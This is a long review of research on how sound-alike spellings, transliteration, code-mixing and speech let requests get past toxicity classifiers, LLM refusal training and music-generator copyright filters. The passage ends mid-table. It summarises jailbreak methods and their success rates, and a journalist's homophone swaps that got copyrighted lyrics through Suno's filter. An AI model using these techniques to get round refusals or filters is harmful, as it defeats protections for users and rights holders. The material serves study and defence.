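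*Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify toxic texts in Chouxiang, a playful internet style that mixes homophones, emojis and slang, such as 主包 (*zhǔbāo*) for 主播 (*zhǔbō*, "streamer"). About half of the texts were toxic, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 judged 75% of the texts correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 73% and GPT-5.2 69%. Small models, which a platform might prefer because they make it cheaper to check every post, did worse. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was right 64% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter version only 47%.

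The models also had to translate the texts into standard Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 45% of its translations fully correct. Translations were better when a model had recognised that the text used a homophone. Lin and colleagues found no such link for disguises based on appearance or meaning, which suggests that noticing the wordplay is a large part of working out what a homophone stands for.

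Newer models seem to be better at handling disguises based on appearance. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same posts with and without altered characters. The alterations raised the miss rate for harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.7. In the 2025 benchmark, split and similar-looking characters had each lowered detection by about 17 points. The two benchmarks used different posts and alterations, so the models may account for only part of the improvement. Nobody has yet published an equally careful comparison for homophones alone on models this recent.

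The most recent models in these studies can often restore a disguised message when the task calls for it. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 3,600 messages that invite people to a website and are disguised with homophones, look-alikes, split characters and stray symbols. Models had to recover each message's exact text, purpose and web address. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three right in 73.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 65.7%, and Kimi K2.6 in only 16.1%. About 1% of the characters in GPT-5.6 Sol's restored messages were wrong.

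These models were asked to restore a disguised message, but a model that moderates a website must first detect the disguise among posts that are nearly all written normally. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in 19.

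## How sound-alike spellings get past refusal training

A toxicity classifier can miss a disguised insult because it doesn't recognise the word. A chatbot that gives a useful answer to a disguised request has understood it, so its failure to refuse needs a different explanation.

### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the explanation that many later studies start from. A chatbot is first pre-trained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, so it includes slang, typing errors, text-message spellings and sentences in two languages. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer and less varied examples. The model can therefore learn to understand many ways of writing without learning to refuse harmful requests written in them. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

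Suppose "kapital" appeared often enough in the pre-training data of the quiz site's chatbot that the chatbot treats it as "capital". If every example in its refusal training used the standard spelling, the chatbot may refuse a question about the "capital" of France but answer the same question when it is spelled "kapital".

Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data in letters, digits and a few symbols, which turns "capital" into "Y2FwaXRhbA==". They took or adapted 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the prompts in their plain English form, 9% when the researchers encoded them, and 34% when they also asked for an encoded reply.

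The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded prompts, because it usually couldn't interpret them. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models could become easier to attack in this way, since refusal training may not have covered their new abilities.

Disguises closer to sound-alike spelling had less effect. GPT-4 answered three of the 32 prompts in leetspeak and five with the vowels removed, compared with one in plain English. Claude v1.3 answered none in leetspeak and two without vowels. Wei and colleagues didn't test respelling by sound, and they couldn't see OpenAI's or Anthropic's training text, so their evidence for the cause is indirect.

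### Hindi, English and respelled key words

Sound-alike spellings are a good test of the theory because they are common in everyday writing. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) point out in *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun* that people who speak English as a second language often spell words as they hear them, such as "dezain" for "design". Many Indians also mix Hindi and English in Latin letters, so a model has probably seen both habits in pre-training.

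Aswal and Jaiswal chose 460 harmful questions from three public collections, 20 from each of 23 categories. They rewrote each question as a hypothetical scenario in English, then mixed in Hindi, and finally respelled the sensitive words by hand. They had tried to automate the last step with the method of Le and colleagues, but were not satisfied with the results. The equivalent prompts on the quiz site would be:

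- English: "What is the capital of France?"
- Code-mixed: "France ki capital kya hai?"
- Code-mixed and respelled: "France ki kapital kya hai?"

The respelling was light. It changed an average of four or five tokens in each prompt, or about 11% of the text.

Four models answered each prompt six times, with a different amount of randomness each time. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the attack had succeeded and whether the answer was relevant to the original English prompt. The relevance rate leaves out refusals.

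| Model | Success: English | Success: code-mixed | Success: respelled | Relevance: English | Relevance: code-mixed | Relevance: respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 98% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 99% | 94% | 74% |

As the theory predicts, each change to the prompt made GPT-4o mini and Llama more likely to give a harmful answer, and nearly all their answers stayed relevant. The differences are too large to be explained by chance. For Llama, the 95% confidence intervals for the rate of harmful answers are 4% to 8% in English, 31% to 38% with code-mixing and 59% to 66% with respelling.

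Gemma and Mistral did not follow this pattern. Code-mixing raised the attack success rate on Gemma to 65%, but respelling lowered it to 55%, and Mistral's rate ended where it had started. Both models seem to have had trouble reading the respelled words. Based on the relevance scores, about a third of Gemma's answers and a quarter of Mistral's had little to do with the original request when the key words were respelled. A model can't give the forbidden answer if it can't read the request, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't help with prompts in Base64.

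The results for Gemma and Mistral are compatible with mismatched generalisation, which predicts that an attack will succeed only where a model can understand respelled prompts that its refusal training doesn't cover. But they contradict the broader claim that respelling makes prompts more dangerous for models in general. Aswal and Jaiswal call the vulnerability architectural and write that success rose from English to the respelled prompts in all four models, but in Mistral it rose only from 67.6% to 68.0%.

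### What the respelling contributed

Aswal and Jaiswal did not test respelled words in an otherwise English prompt, such as "What is the kapital of France?" So their results can't show whether respelling works by itself or only when the surrounding text is partly Hindi.

The code-mixed and respelled prompts differ in wording as well as spelling. In an example that Aswal and Jaiswal print in full, the code-mixed version keeps the English words "specific" and "purpose", while the respelled version replaces them with the Hindi words "vishisht" and "uddeshy". If they did this in many prompts, some of the increase they attribute to respelling may come from the extra Hindi.

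The highest success rate they report for text, 99%, came from using a jailbreak template on Gemma. The template is a ready-made text that tells the model to play a character without rules. It worked equally well on the plain English prompts, so the spelling doesn't explain the result.

Templates made respelled prompts less successful on the better-protected models. On GPT-4o mini, respelled prompts succeeded half the time alone, but at most 18% of the time inside any of the four templates. For Llama, the rate fell from 63% to at most 21%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks which fail separately can succeed in combination because together they take the prompt further from the training examples. Here the combination did worse than respelling alone, probably because refusal training had covered this kind of role-play and the template made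 the attack easier to recognize.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o mini judged its own answers as well as those of the other models. All four text models are also small and, as of late 2026, old.

Many services add a safety classifier that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 61% of Aswal and Jaiswal's English prompts but only 7.4% of the respelled ones, so it would have done little to make up for the missing refusals. Perspective's recall fell much less in Ye and colleagues' test, but they altered only one word per comment, while Aswal and Jaiswal also changed much of the language.

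### Requests for pictures

The same study's image generation tests include a more recent model. Aswal and Jaiswal used 100 prompts, 20 for each of five kinds of harmful picture, and again wrote three versions of each prompt. The table shows the success rates without a jailbreak template.

| Image generator | English | Code-mixed | Code-mixed and respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 20% | 29% | 65% |
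| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 30% | 19% | 25% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 45% | 48% | 65% |

Results from Google's Nano Banana Pro, which is based on Gemini 3 Pro, are some of the best evidence that respelling matters. Code-mixing alone barely changed the attack success rate, but respelling raised it by 17 percentage points. At least 93% of the model's pictures matched the request in every version, so it could evidently interpret the new spellings. The effect was largest for pictures expressing caste hatred, where one of 20 prompts succeeded originally, two with code-mixing, and nine with respelling. These figures are rough because each category had only 20 prompts.

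Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 23 of the respelled prompts, down from 34 of the English ones. It seems to be an exception because Google runs a separate content filter on the model's output. That filter made up for the lost refusals, blocking 53 of the respelled prompts compared with 39 of the English ones.

### Mixing languages without respelling

Code-mixing can weaken refusal without deliberate misspelling. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, mixed English into ten other languages, including Arabic, German, Hindi and Japanese. About 60% of each prompt was in the other language, which also supplied the grammar. They compared these prompts with English versions on three small models and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

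On prompts about widely recognised harms, the average attack success rate rose from 9% to 68% for Microsoft's Phi, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B. The attack also worked in German, which shares many word parts with English, raising Phi's rate from 8% to 84%.

In Aswal and Jaiswal's test, code-mixing raised the share of harmful prompts Mistral answered only slightly, from 68% to 74%. The two studies differ mainly in their results for English prompts, of which Mistral answered 68% in Aswal and Jaiswal's test and 18% in the other. Aswal and Jaiswal phrased all of theirs as hypothetical scenarios, which may have weakened Mistral's refusals even before code-mixing. Because Mistral already answered most of their English prompts, code-mixing had little room to raise the rate.

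Attacks also seem to succeed more often when they mix more languages, particularly languages with little training text, according to earlier tests described in the survey *Code Mixologist* (2026). Aswal and Jaiswal compared this approach with their own method, which uses respelled Hindi and English, and found that theirs succeeded more often and produced more relevant answers. A prompt in many languages is harder for the model to understand, which again limits what an attacker can get from it.

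### Arabic and Indian languages in Latin letters

Transliteration means writing one language in the script of another, usually by sound. Arabic speakers often write text messages in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that English lacks. In this style, called Arabizi, صباح (*ṣabāḥ*, "morning") is written "9ba7".

In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) translated 520 harmful prompts into Arabic and converted them into three spellings in Latin letters. One was Arabizi with digits, another replaced the digits with ordinary letters, and the third marked special sounds with accents. They read every reply from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet themselves. The table leaves out replies that only translated or converted the prompt.

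| Spelling | GPT-4 refused | GPT-4 misunderstood | GPT-4 unsafe | Claude refused | Claude misunderstood | Claude unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 95% | 2% | 2.5% | 99% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Arabizi with digits | 17% | 61% | 3.5% | 45% | 52% | 1.9% |
| Arabizi without digits | 32% | 46% | 10.2% | 61% | 33% | 4.6% |
| Accented letters | 36% | 29% | 12.1% | 90% | 7% | 2.9% |

When prompts were written in Arabizi with digits, 83% of GPT-4's replies contained no refusal, but only 3.5% were unsafe. In most of the replies without a refusal, GPT-4 had misunderstood the prompt. Counting them all as successful attacks would therefore overstate the success rate.

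GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers to the spellings it understood better, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Claude understood the accented spelling best of all and still refused 90% of those prompts, so refusal can carry over to an unusual spelling. But at least 14% of those refusals cited copyright, apparently because certain word combinations triggered a standard reply, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm.

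A larger study found that Latin letters made jailbreaks less successful. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, in 12 South Asian languages. The average success rate fell from 75.5% in native scripts to 41.6% in Latin letters, and to 48.8% when prompts alternated between the two.

But in these prompts, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri put harmless tasks, built from Wikipedia text, inside instructions typical of jailbreaks. The model had to state in a fixed format whether it was complying, refusing or abstaining, and compliance counted as a successful jailbreak. The attack counted as a failure if the model abstained because it couldn't read the Latin spelling, or if it broke the required format. The drop may therefore reflect poorer understanding rather than better safety. Software produced the Latin spellings, so they may differ from what people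 type.

### Is the tokeniser to blame?

Aswal and Jaiswal argue that respelling works because the tokeniser splits the sensitive words differently. They tested this on Llama 3 by using integrated gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a refusal beginning with words such as "I cannot provide".

The method starts from a blank input and changes it into the real prompt in small steps. At each step, it measures how much a slight change in each token would alter the score for the refusal. If F is that score, x is a token's value in the prompt and b is its value in the blank input, the token's contribution is

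(x − b) × the average of ∂F/∂x over all the steps.

A real token has a long list of values, so the program does this for each value and adds up the results. Suppose the refusal score is 0.1 for the blank input and 0.9 for a question about the capital of France. The contributions of all the tokens then add up to 0.8, and "capital" might account for 0.6 of that.

In Aswal and Jaiswal's main example, the words "hate" and "speech" contributed strongly to the refusal, both in the English prompt and in the code-mixed prompt that left them in English. When the researchers respelled "hate" as "haet", the tokeniser split it into "ha" and "et", which contributed little. "Discrimination" also lost its influence, but the researchers had translated it into Hindi, as *bhedbhav*, rather than respelling it.

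Aswal and Jaiswal's choice of examples favours their explanation, because they analysed only prompts that had mostly failed with code-mixing and mostly succeeded after respelling. Something about the respelled versions must have made the model less likely to refuse, and the altered words are the obvious candidates. The analysis doesn't show whether this happened because the words were split into smaller tokens or because the model had weaker links between the altered words and refusal.

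Banerjee and colleagues found a similar loss of influence in words that kept their spelling. In one of their examples, the influence score for "immigrants" fell from 0.87 in an English prompt to 0.41 in a mixture of Hindi and English, and the score for "deface" fell from 0.79 to 0.28. A different split into tokens can't easily explain these drops, because both words were still in standard English. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because they measure each word's influence on the answer the model gave, and the model answered the two prompts differently.

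Aswal and Jaiswal's own study of Llama's layers is also evidence against the tokeniser as the explanation. Llama 3 8B processes a prompt in 32 successive layers. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal values, to tell harmful English prompts from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes to the respelled prompts.

In layers 7 to 17, the probes were about 99% accurate. By the middle of the network, Llama had evidently pieced the respelled words together and represented the harmful requests much as it did in English. In layers 24 to 32, the probes did little better than chance. If the odd tokens had hidden the meaning, the probes should have failed in the middle layers too.

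Probes alone can't show whether the later layers fail to turn the recognised meaning into a refusal. The information a probe finds may play no part in the model's answer, and late layers may still contain the information in a form that a probe trained on English can't detect. When Aswal and Jaiswal retrained the late layers to represent both kinds of prompt alike, the probes worked again, but attack success fell only from 46% to 40%.

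The tokeniser still matters because it turns the respelled word into different tokens. But even if it kept "haet" in one piece, the model would still have to learn that the word deserves the same refusal as "hate". Models can also refuse prompts made of unfamiliar tokens. GPT-4 refused 95% of the prompts in Arabic script, although their tokens had almost nothing in common with the English ones. The evidence points more to a gap in what refusal training covers than to a fault in the tokeniser.

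### Meaning that a model can recover but does not use

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested whether models can work out what a disguised request means, which neither refusal rates nor probes show directly. The test did not ask the models to answer the requests. It covered ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and three kinds of rewriting: Arabic into Arabizi, Hindi into ITRANS (a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin letters) and English into leetspeak.

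Bin Safi showed each model a rewritten request and four similar candidate meanings in the original script, then checked which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. The model wrote nothing, so it could not refuse. Bin Safi moved the correct answer through all four positions, because small models tend to favour a particular letter, and left out models that couldn't handle the format. In 10 of the 12 remaining combinations of model and rewriting, the model chose correctly more than 76% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

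The same models behaved very differently when they received the requests as ordinary prompts. The table shows the average across all ten models for 200 harmful requests in each form.

| Form | Refused | Off topic | Unusable | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Arabizi | 25% | 64% | 6% | 5% |
| Hindi script | 93% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| ITRANS | 32% | 58% | 2% | 9% |
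| English | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Leetspeak | 48% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

Refusals became much rarer, but coherent text about something else replaced most of them. Even an on-topic reply could be a harmless warning. Only 1% of the 12,000 replies contained specific, usable harmful content, and no model exceeded 4.5% on any rewriting. The replies were at most 96 tokens long, but a smaller test with 256 tokens gave a similar result.

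These models could pick out the meaning of a disguised request in a test, but when they wrote a reply they mostly neither used that meaning nor answered the request. They refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified, compared with 8% of the rest. Simple mismatched generalisation predicts instead that a model will understand the request and answer it.

Choosing from four options is easier than interpreting a prompt unaided, so the test may overstate the models' ability. The models might also have matched syllables rather than meanings, because Arabizi sounds like Arabic. Bin Safi checked for this by offering the answers in English, and the models identified between 47% and 76% of the meanings, lower than before but still well above chance.

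In a further test, Bin Safi asked five models to convert the request back to its original script and then answer it. Refusals became more common in 11 of 15 combinations of model and transliteration scheme. For Gemma 3 4B with ITRANS, the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. So the refusal training still worked, but the disguised text had not triggered it.

Bin Safi also investigated what caused the remaining refusals. Earlier research had found that refusal depends partly on one direction in a model's activations, roughly the average difference between those for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing that direction makes a model refuse less. When Bin Safi removed the Arabic refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B, the model stopped refusing all 17 of the Arabizi requests in the test. Removing the English direction stopped only 12 of Gemma's 41 leetspeak refusals and none of Llama 3.2 3B's 46. Both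 models understood leetspeak well, so they must have refused those requests partly through another mechanism. The samples are small, but they suggest that refusing a disguised request doesn't always depend on the same mechanism as refusing the original.

### What might change with larger models

Bin Safi's results could mean that small models are fairly safe from sound-alike spellings because they don't make good use of what they can read. A more capable model might give the harmful answer, or it might recognise the request and refuse. Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the ten models, refused 74% of the Arabizi requests and gave specific harmful answers to 4%, both the highest rates in the study.

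None of these studies tested sound-alike spellings of harmful requests on the leading text models of late 2026. Such models can often understand disguised text, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with most of the Chinese messages in RiskChainBench. That satisfies one half of Wei and colleagues' theory. It is unknown whether text models now refuse harmful requests in every disguise they can understand, and Nano Banana Pro's pictures are a reason not to assume that they do.

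## Sound-alike lyrics, copyright filters and spoken prompts

A chatbot has to recover the meaning of a respelled request to give a harmful answer, but a music generator can sing respelled lyrics without recovering their meaning. Nonsense words with the right sounds still fit the original tune.

Suno, a commercial service, and YuE, an open model, turn lyrics and an optional description of the style into a song with vocals. Suno compares submitted lyrics with copyrighted text and rejects any that match, to stop users from getting the generator to reproduce songs from its training data.

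### How lyrics can bring back a melody

Music models train on recordings paired with their lyrics. Each syllable is sung on particular notes, and stressed syllables tend to fall on strong beats. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) calls lyrics "an unusually precise condition" for a generator because the full lyrics of a hit fit only one song and its covers, while a description such as "sad piano ballad" fits thousands of recordings.

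Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Bob's Confetti*, tested whether a generator needs the exact lyrics to reproduce a song. They replaced parts of well-known lyrics with phrases that sound similar but mean something else, such as "Bob's confetti" for "mom's spaghetti" in Eminem's "Lose Yourself". The two phrases are less alike than most near-homophones, but both have four syllables, the same stress pattern and the ending "-etti". Roh and colleagues call the link between a sound pattern and a particular song phonetic memorisation when it is strong enough for the pattern alone to make the generator reproduce the music.

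### Scoring how alike two lines sound

A small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the new lyrics, and a program scored each version on seven measures, each from 0 to 1. For English, the program looked up each word's phonemes in a pronouncing dictionary. The demo page for *Bob's Confetti* includes a version of "Jingle Bell Rock" that replaces "rock" with "sock". The dictionary writes these words as R-AA-K and S-AA-K, where AA is the vowel.

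| Measure | "Rock" and "sock" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme sequence | 2 of 3 match in order: 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 3) | 0.67 |
| Rhyme | Both end in AA-K | 1 |
| Number of syllables | One each | 1 |
| Stress pattern | Both stressed | 1 |
| Shared phonemes | 2 shared out of 4 different ones | 0.50 |
| Pattern of consonants and vowels | Both consonant, vowel, consonant | 1 |
| Stressed vowel | AA in both | 1 |

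The overall score is the average, 6.17 ÷ 7 = 0.88. For a whole song, the program averages the word-pair scores in each line, then averages the line scores. Roh and colleagues kept versions that scored at least 0.65.

This measure is lenient. "Rock" and "fish" have no phonemes in common, but they score 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 because both are single stressed syllables with the same pattern of consonants and vowels. An unchanged word scores 1, so lyrics can also score high because the program changed very little.

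### How close the songs came

Roh and colleagues submitted the new lyrics to Suno and used an AI judge based on the audio version of GPT-4o to compare the results with the original recordings. They also tried random lyrics and paraphrases that kept the meaning but not the sound.

| Lyrics | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 13.7% |
| Paraphrased | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 42.2% |
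| Sound-alike | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 91% |

The 91% is higher than the average in the paper's song-by-song results, which is about 76% on the same three measures. Those results cover eleven songs, with three generated versions of each. The four K-pop songs average 90%, the three rap songs 80%, and the four English-language pop songs 58%. "Let It Be" and "Espresso" reached about 45%, hardly more than the average paraphrase.

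The comparison groups were also small, with six songs from random lyrics and eight from paraphrases. Sound-alike lyrics probably reproduce more of the music than paraphrases do, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

All eleven songs were hits. Hits tend to appear in training data many times, for example as covers and live recordings, so a model is especially likely to have memorised them. The results may not apply to obscure songs.

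Lyrics that sounded more like the original didn't reliably produce more similar music. The lyrics for Kendrick Lamar's "HUMBLE." had a phonetic score of 0.73, but the melody scored 0.90. For "Let It Be", the figures were 0.86 and 0.45. Across the eleven songs, the correlations between the phonetic score and the judge's scores were weak (0.24 to 0.40) and not statistically significant. Roh and colleagues suggest that once the lyrics sound similar enough, the amount of training data for a song or genre may matter more.

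Some of the effect may come from words that didn't change. Roh and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that compares texts by meaning, to measure how close the new lyrics were to the originals. The five songs with the closest lyrics all scored at least 0.80 for melody, while the other six averaged about 0.6. A useful control would have replaced the same words with others that have the same number of syllables but sound different.

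### Who judged the similarity

The AI judge scored matching pairs of songs between 65 and 92 out of 100, and mismatched pairs between 12 and 30. It can evidently detect whether a generated song is based on a particular original. But its input included the lyrics as well as the music, so it might have recognised a famous song from its words and overrated the similarity of the melodies.

Fifteen listeners, told to ignore the lyrics, also rated how similar YuE's songs were to the originals on a five-point scale. When YuE was given the exact lyrics, the median rating ranged from about 2.9 in English to 3.7 in Mandarin. When it was given paraphrases, the median was between 1.6 and 1.8. This supports the claim that exact lyrics can make YuE reproduce the original music, but the listeners did not rate any songs with sound-alike lyrics.

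A larger study suggests that close copies are uncommon even with the real lyrics. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the open model ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs, changing only the artists' names. Software that recognises cover versions then compared each result with all 2,000 originals. The original song was among the ten best matches in 2.2% of cases, or 5.5% if the model first wrote a description of the style. Chance would give 0.5%. ACE-Step's developers haven't documented its training data, so some of the songs may not have been in it.

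The lyrics also influenced the model more subtly. A simple classifier using the model's internal values could pick the right artist out of 100 for 34% of the songs, compared with 8.5% for a classifier that only counted words. A generator may therefore pick up an artist's style from lyrics without reproducing a particular song.

### A newspaper-style test of the filter

*Journalist exposes how easy it is to bypass Suno’s copyright safeguards* (We Rave You, 2026) describes a test of Suno's filters that Terrence O'Brien ran for The Verge in April 2026. Suno blocked unchanged lyrics but often accepted them after small spelling changes. According to AIChief, replacing "rain" with "reign" and "sweet" with "suite" was enough to get the lyrics of Beyoncé's "Freedom" past the filters, and the lyrics after the first verse and chorus needed no changes.

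These are true homophones, so the sung words sound the same. The test is good evidence that the lyric filter was weak. It can't show that the lyrics alone reproduced the music, because O'Brien also uploaded altered copies of the recordings for Suno to build on.

The trade publication CMU saw examples in which Suno produced the complete lyrics of well-known songs over music that sounded nothing like the originals.

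### Did the model recognise the sound?

To explain their results, Roh and colleagues examined YuE's text encoder, the part of the model that turns lyrics into numbers. They averaged the values for all tokens in each set of lyrics, then compared the original and sound-alike versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of values point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.90 in YuE and 0.71 in Sentence-BERT. They concluded that YuE represents the sound of lyrics more than their meaning.

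The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. An average of token values ignores word order, so lyrics that share most of their words will look alike whatever the other words sound like. Typical similarity scores can also differ between models, so 0.90 in one and 0.71 in the other are hard to compare without the scores for paraphrases and unrelated lyrics. And the sound-alike results came from Suno, whose internal values outsiders can't examine.

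"APT.", by Rosé and Bruno Mars, contradicts the explanation. Its new lyrics had a similarity of only 0.51 in YuE, but Suno's melody still scored 0.89. Roh and colleagues suggest that the link between sound and music may sometimes arise later, when a model generates the audio.

### A music video from altered lyrics

Roh and colleagues also gave the altered "Lose Yourself" lyrics to Veo 3, Google's video generator, without describing any images. It produced a video of a hooded rapper in a dim urban setting, much like the original music video. The exact lyrics produced a closer match, and the voice and rhythm of the soundtrack resembled the original too.

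The video may show that a pattern of sounds can bring back memorised images, as Roh and colleagues argue, but Veo 3 might have produced a similar scene for any rap lyrics. Hooded rappers in dark streets are common in rap videos, and the altered text still reads like rap and keeps many of the original words. In the earlier tests with respelled picture requests, by contrast, the prompt described what the picture should show.

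### Why a filter for sound and meaning failed

Roh and colleagues expected sound-alike lyrics to resemble a protected song in sound but not in meaning. A filter could block lyrics that fit this pattern and allow commentary or songs on a similar theme, which might resemble the original in both sound and meaning. The team tested the idea on three examples of each kind of text.

| Text | Phonetic score | Shared words | Similarity in Sentence-BERT |
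|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Similar in sound and meaning | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Sound-alike lyrics | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The filter failed because the sound-alike lyrics seemed closer in meaning to the original than the harmless texts did. For example, one of the study's versions of "Jingle Bells" turns "Dashing through the snow in a one-horse open sleigh" into "Flashing through the glow in a fun-horse open tray". The two lines share five of their 13 distinct words ("through", "the", "in", "a" and "open"), which gives a score of 5 ÷ 13 = 0.38. The filter counted texts as different in meaning only if they scored below 0.3, so it would let this line through. A paraphrase such as "Riding quickly over white fields in a sled" shares only "in" and "a" with the original and scores 2 ÷ 15 = 0.13.

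Sentence-BERT did no better, because the new lyrics kept the original sentence structure as well as many of its words.

The phonetic score alone separated the three groups. A filter that blocked everything above 0.7 would have caught the lyrics for all eleven songs, which scored at least 0.73. But the harmless texts averaged 0.65, only 0.05 below that cutoff, and three examples are too few to estimate how often the filter would block an original song by mistake.

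A filter based on sound would also stop real parodies. One of the eleven sets of lyrics turns "We Will Rock You" into "We Will Mock You", about a struggling maths teacher, and Suno's music for it resembled the original only moderately. A service has to check the finished song to distinguish a parody with new music from a copy. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes melody-comparison tools as the complement to lyric filters.

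Suno has changed since these tests. In August 2026 it announced audio recognition and a ban on using copyrighted lyrics, according to InternetUA's *Скандальна нейромережа Suno вводить жорсткі обмеження* (2026). By September it had released its v6 models, which record companies are challenging in a new lawsuit (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

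A better lyric filter may not settle the legal question. In a case about six songs, a Munich court ruled in 2026 that Suno's model itself contains copies of the songs, because users can get them back out. The court compared this to storing music as an MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The ruling was not yet final when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported it in July.

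### When the prompt is spoken

Speech has no spelling, so if a player on the quiz site asks aloud for the "kapital" of France, it sounds the same as "capital". The input the safeguards receive depends on how the system processes the recording.

Some voice assistants transcribe speech and pass the text to a chatbot. The speech recogniser picks the words that best fit the sounds and the rest of the sentence. It would normally write "capital", since "kapital" isn't a standard English spelling and "capitol" doesn't fit the sentence. The word list, classifier or chatbot then receives the ordinary word. But transcription can't recover the original words when the substitute only sounds similar, so "Bob's confetti" would not become "mom's spaghetti".

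Other models take audio directly. An audio encoder turns the recording into lists of values or audio tokens, which the language model processes alongside any text. This removes the unusual spelling too, but a text filter has no transcript to check unless the developer adds one. Refusal training on typed requests may also fail to carry over to speech, for the same reason it can fail with unusual spellings.

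*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared typed and spoken requests on twelve models of this second type. It used 50 harmful requests in ordinary words, with a synthetic voice for the spoken versions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 2% | 66% |
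| VITA-1.0 | 12% | 42% |
| Spirit LM | 68% | 30% |
| SpeechGPT | 24% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2% | 0% |
| Average of all twelve | 14.2% | 16.3% |

The averages are similar, but individual models differ widely in both directions. Peng and colleagues think LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 lacked safety training for audio, while Spirit LM and SpeechGPT were worse at handling speech. A model that can't follow a spoken request is unlikely to give a harmful answer, as with GPT-4 and Arabizi.

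Jailbreaks written as text succeeded 49.7% of the time when typed and 37.5% when read aloud. Part of the drop occurred because one of the four methods produced recordings more than five minutes long, which exceeded the models' limits. Attacks designed for audio succeeded 72.9% of the time on average, but some of them tried many versions of a recording and counted as successful if any version worked.

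In a test of five earlier models, speech weakened refusals more consistently. In *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked 350 harmful questions five times each. Typed and spoken questions came with the same instruction to give detailed steps. Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers in 19% of typed attempts and 57% of spoken ones. The figures for its successor, Qwen2-Audio, were 11% and 28%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed below 0.5% in both.

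Learning to process audio seems to have weakened Qwen-Audio's refusal of typed questions as well. The language model it was built on gave harmful answers in only 7% of typed attempts.

A speaker's voice can also affect whether a model refuses. In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that changing the speaker's apparent emotion, age and gender made some open models more likely to comply. A system that passes only a transcript to its chatbot removes those vocal differences along with the sound-alike spelling.

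## Recovering the intended word before checking

Normalisation turns each disguised word in a written message back into its standard spelling before an ordinary word list, classifier or chatbot checks the text. Lee and Ng's hidden Markov model did this for spam. A speech recogniser has the same effect on spoken input when it transcribes "kapital" as "capital".

The main advantage of recovering the intended word first is that the safeguard itself doesn't have to change. Bin Safi's small chatbots, for example, usually refused more often after converting a request back to its original script. The difficulty is recovering the right word without altering harmless ones.

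### Accents, look-alikes and misspellings

Le and colleagues also tested their ANTHRO attack with three normalisers in front of the classifiers. The first removes accents. The second uses a lookup table to replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters. The third is NeuSpell, a neural-network spelling corrector. For comparison, they ran three older rule-based attacks: TextBugger, which makes typos, VIPER, which adds accents, and DeepWordBug, which uses look-alike characters. The table shows attack success rates against RoBERTa, averaged over the three tasks.

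| Attack | No normaliser | Accents and look-alikes removed | NeuSpell added |
|---|---|---|---|
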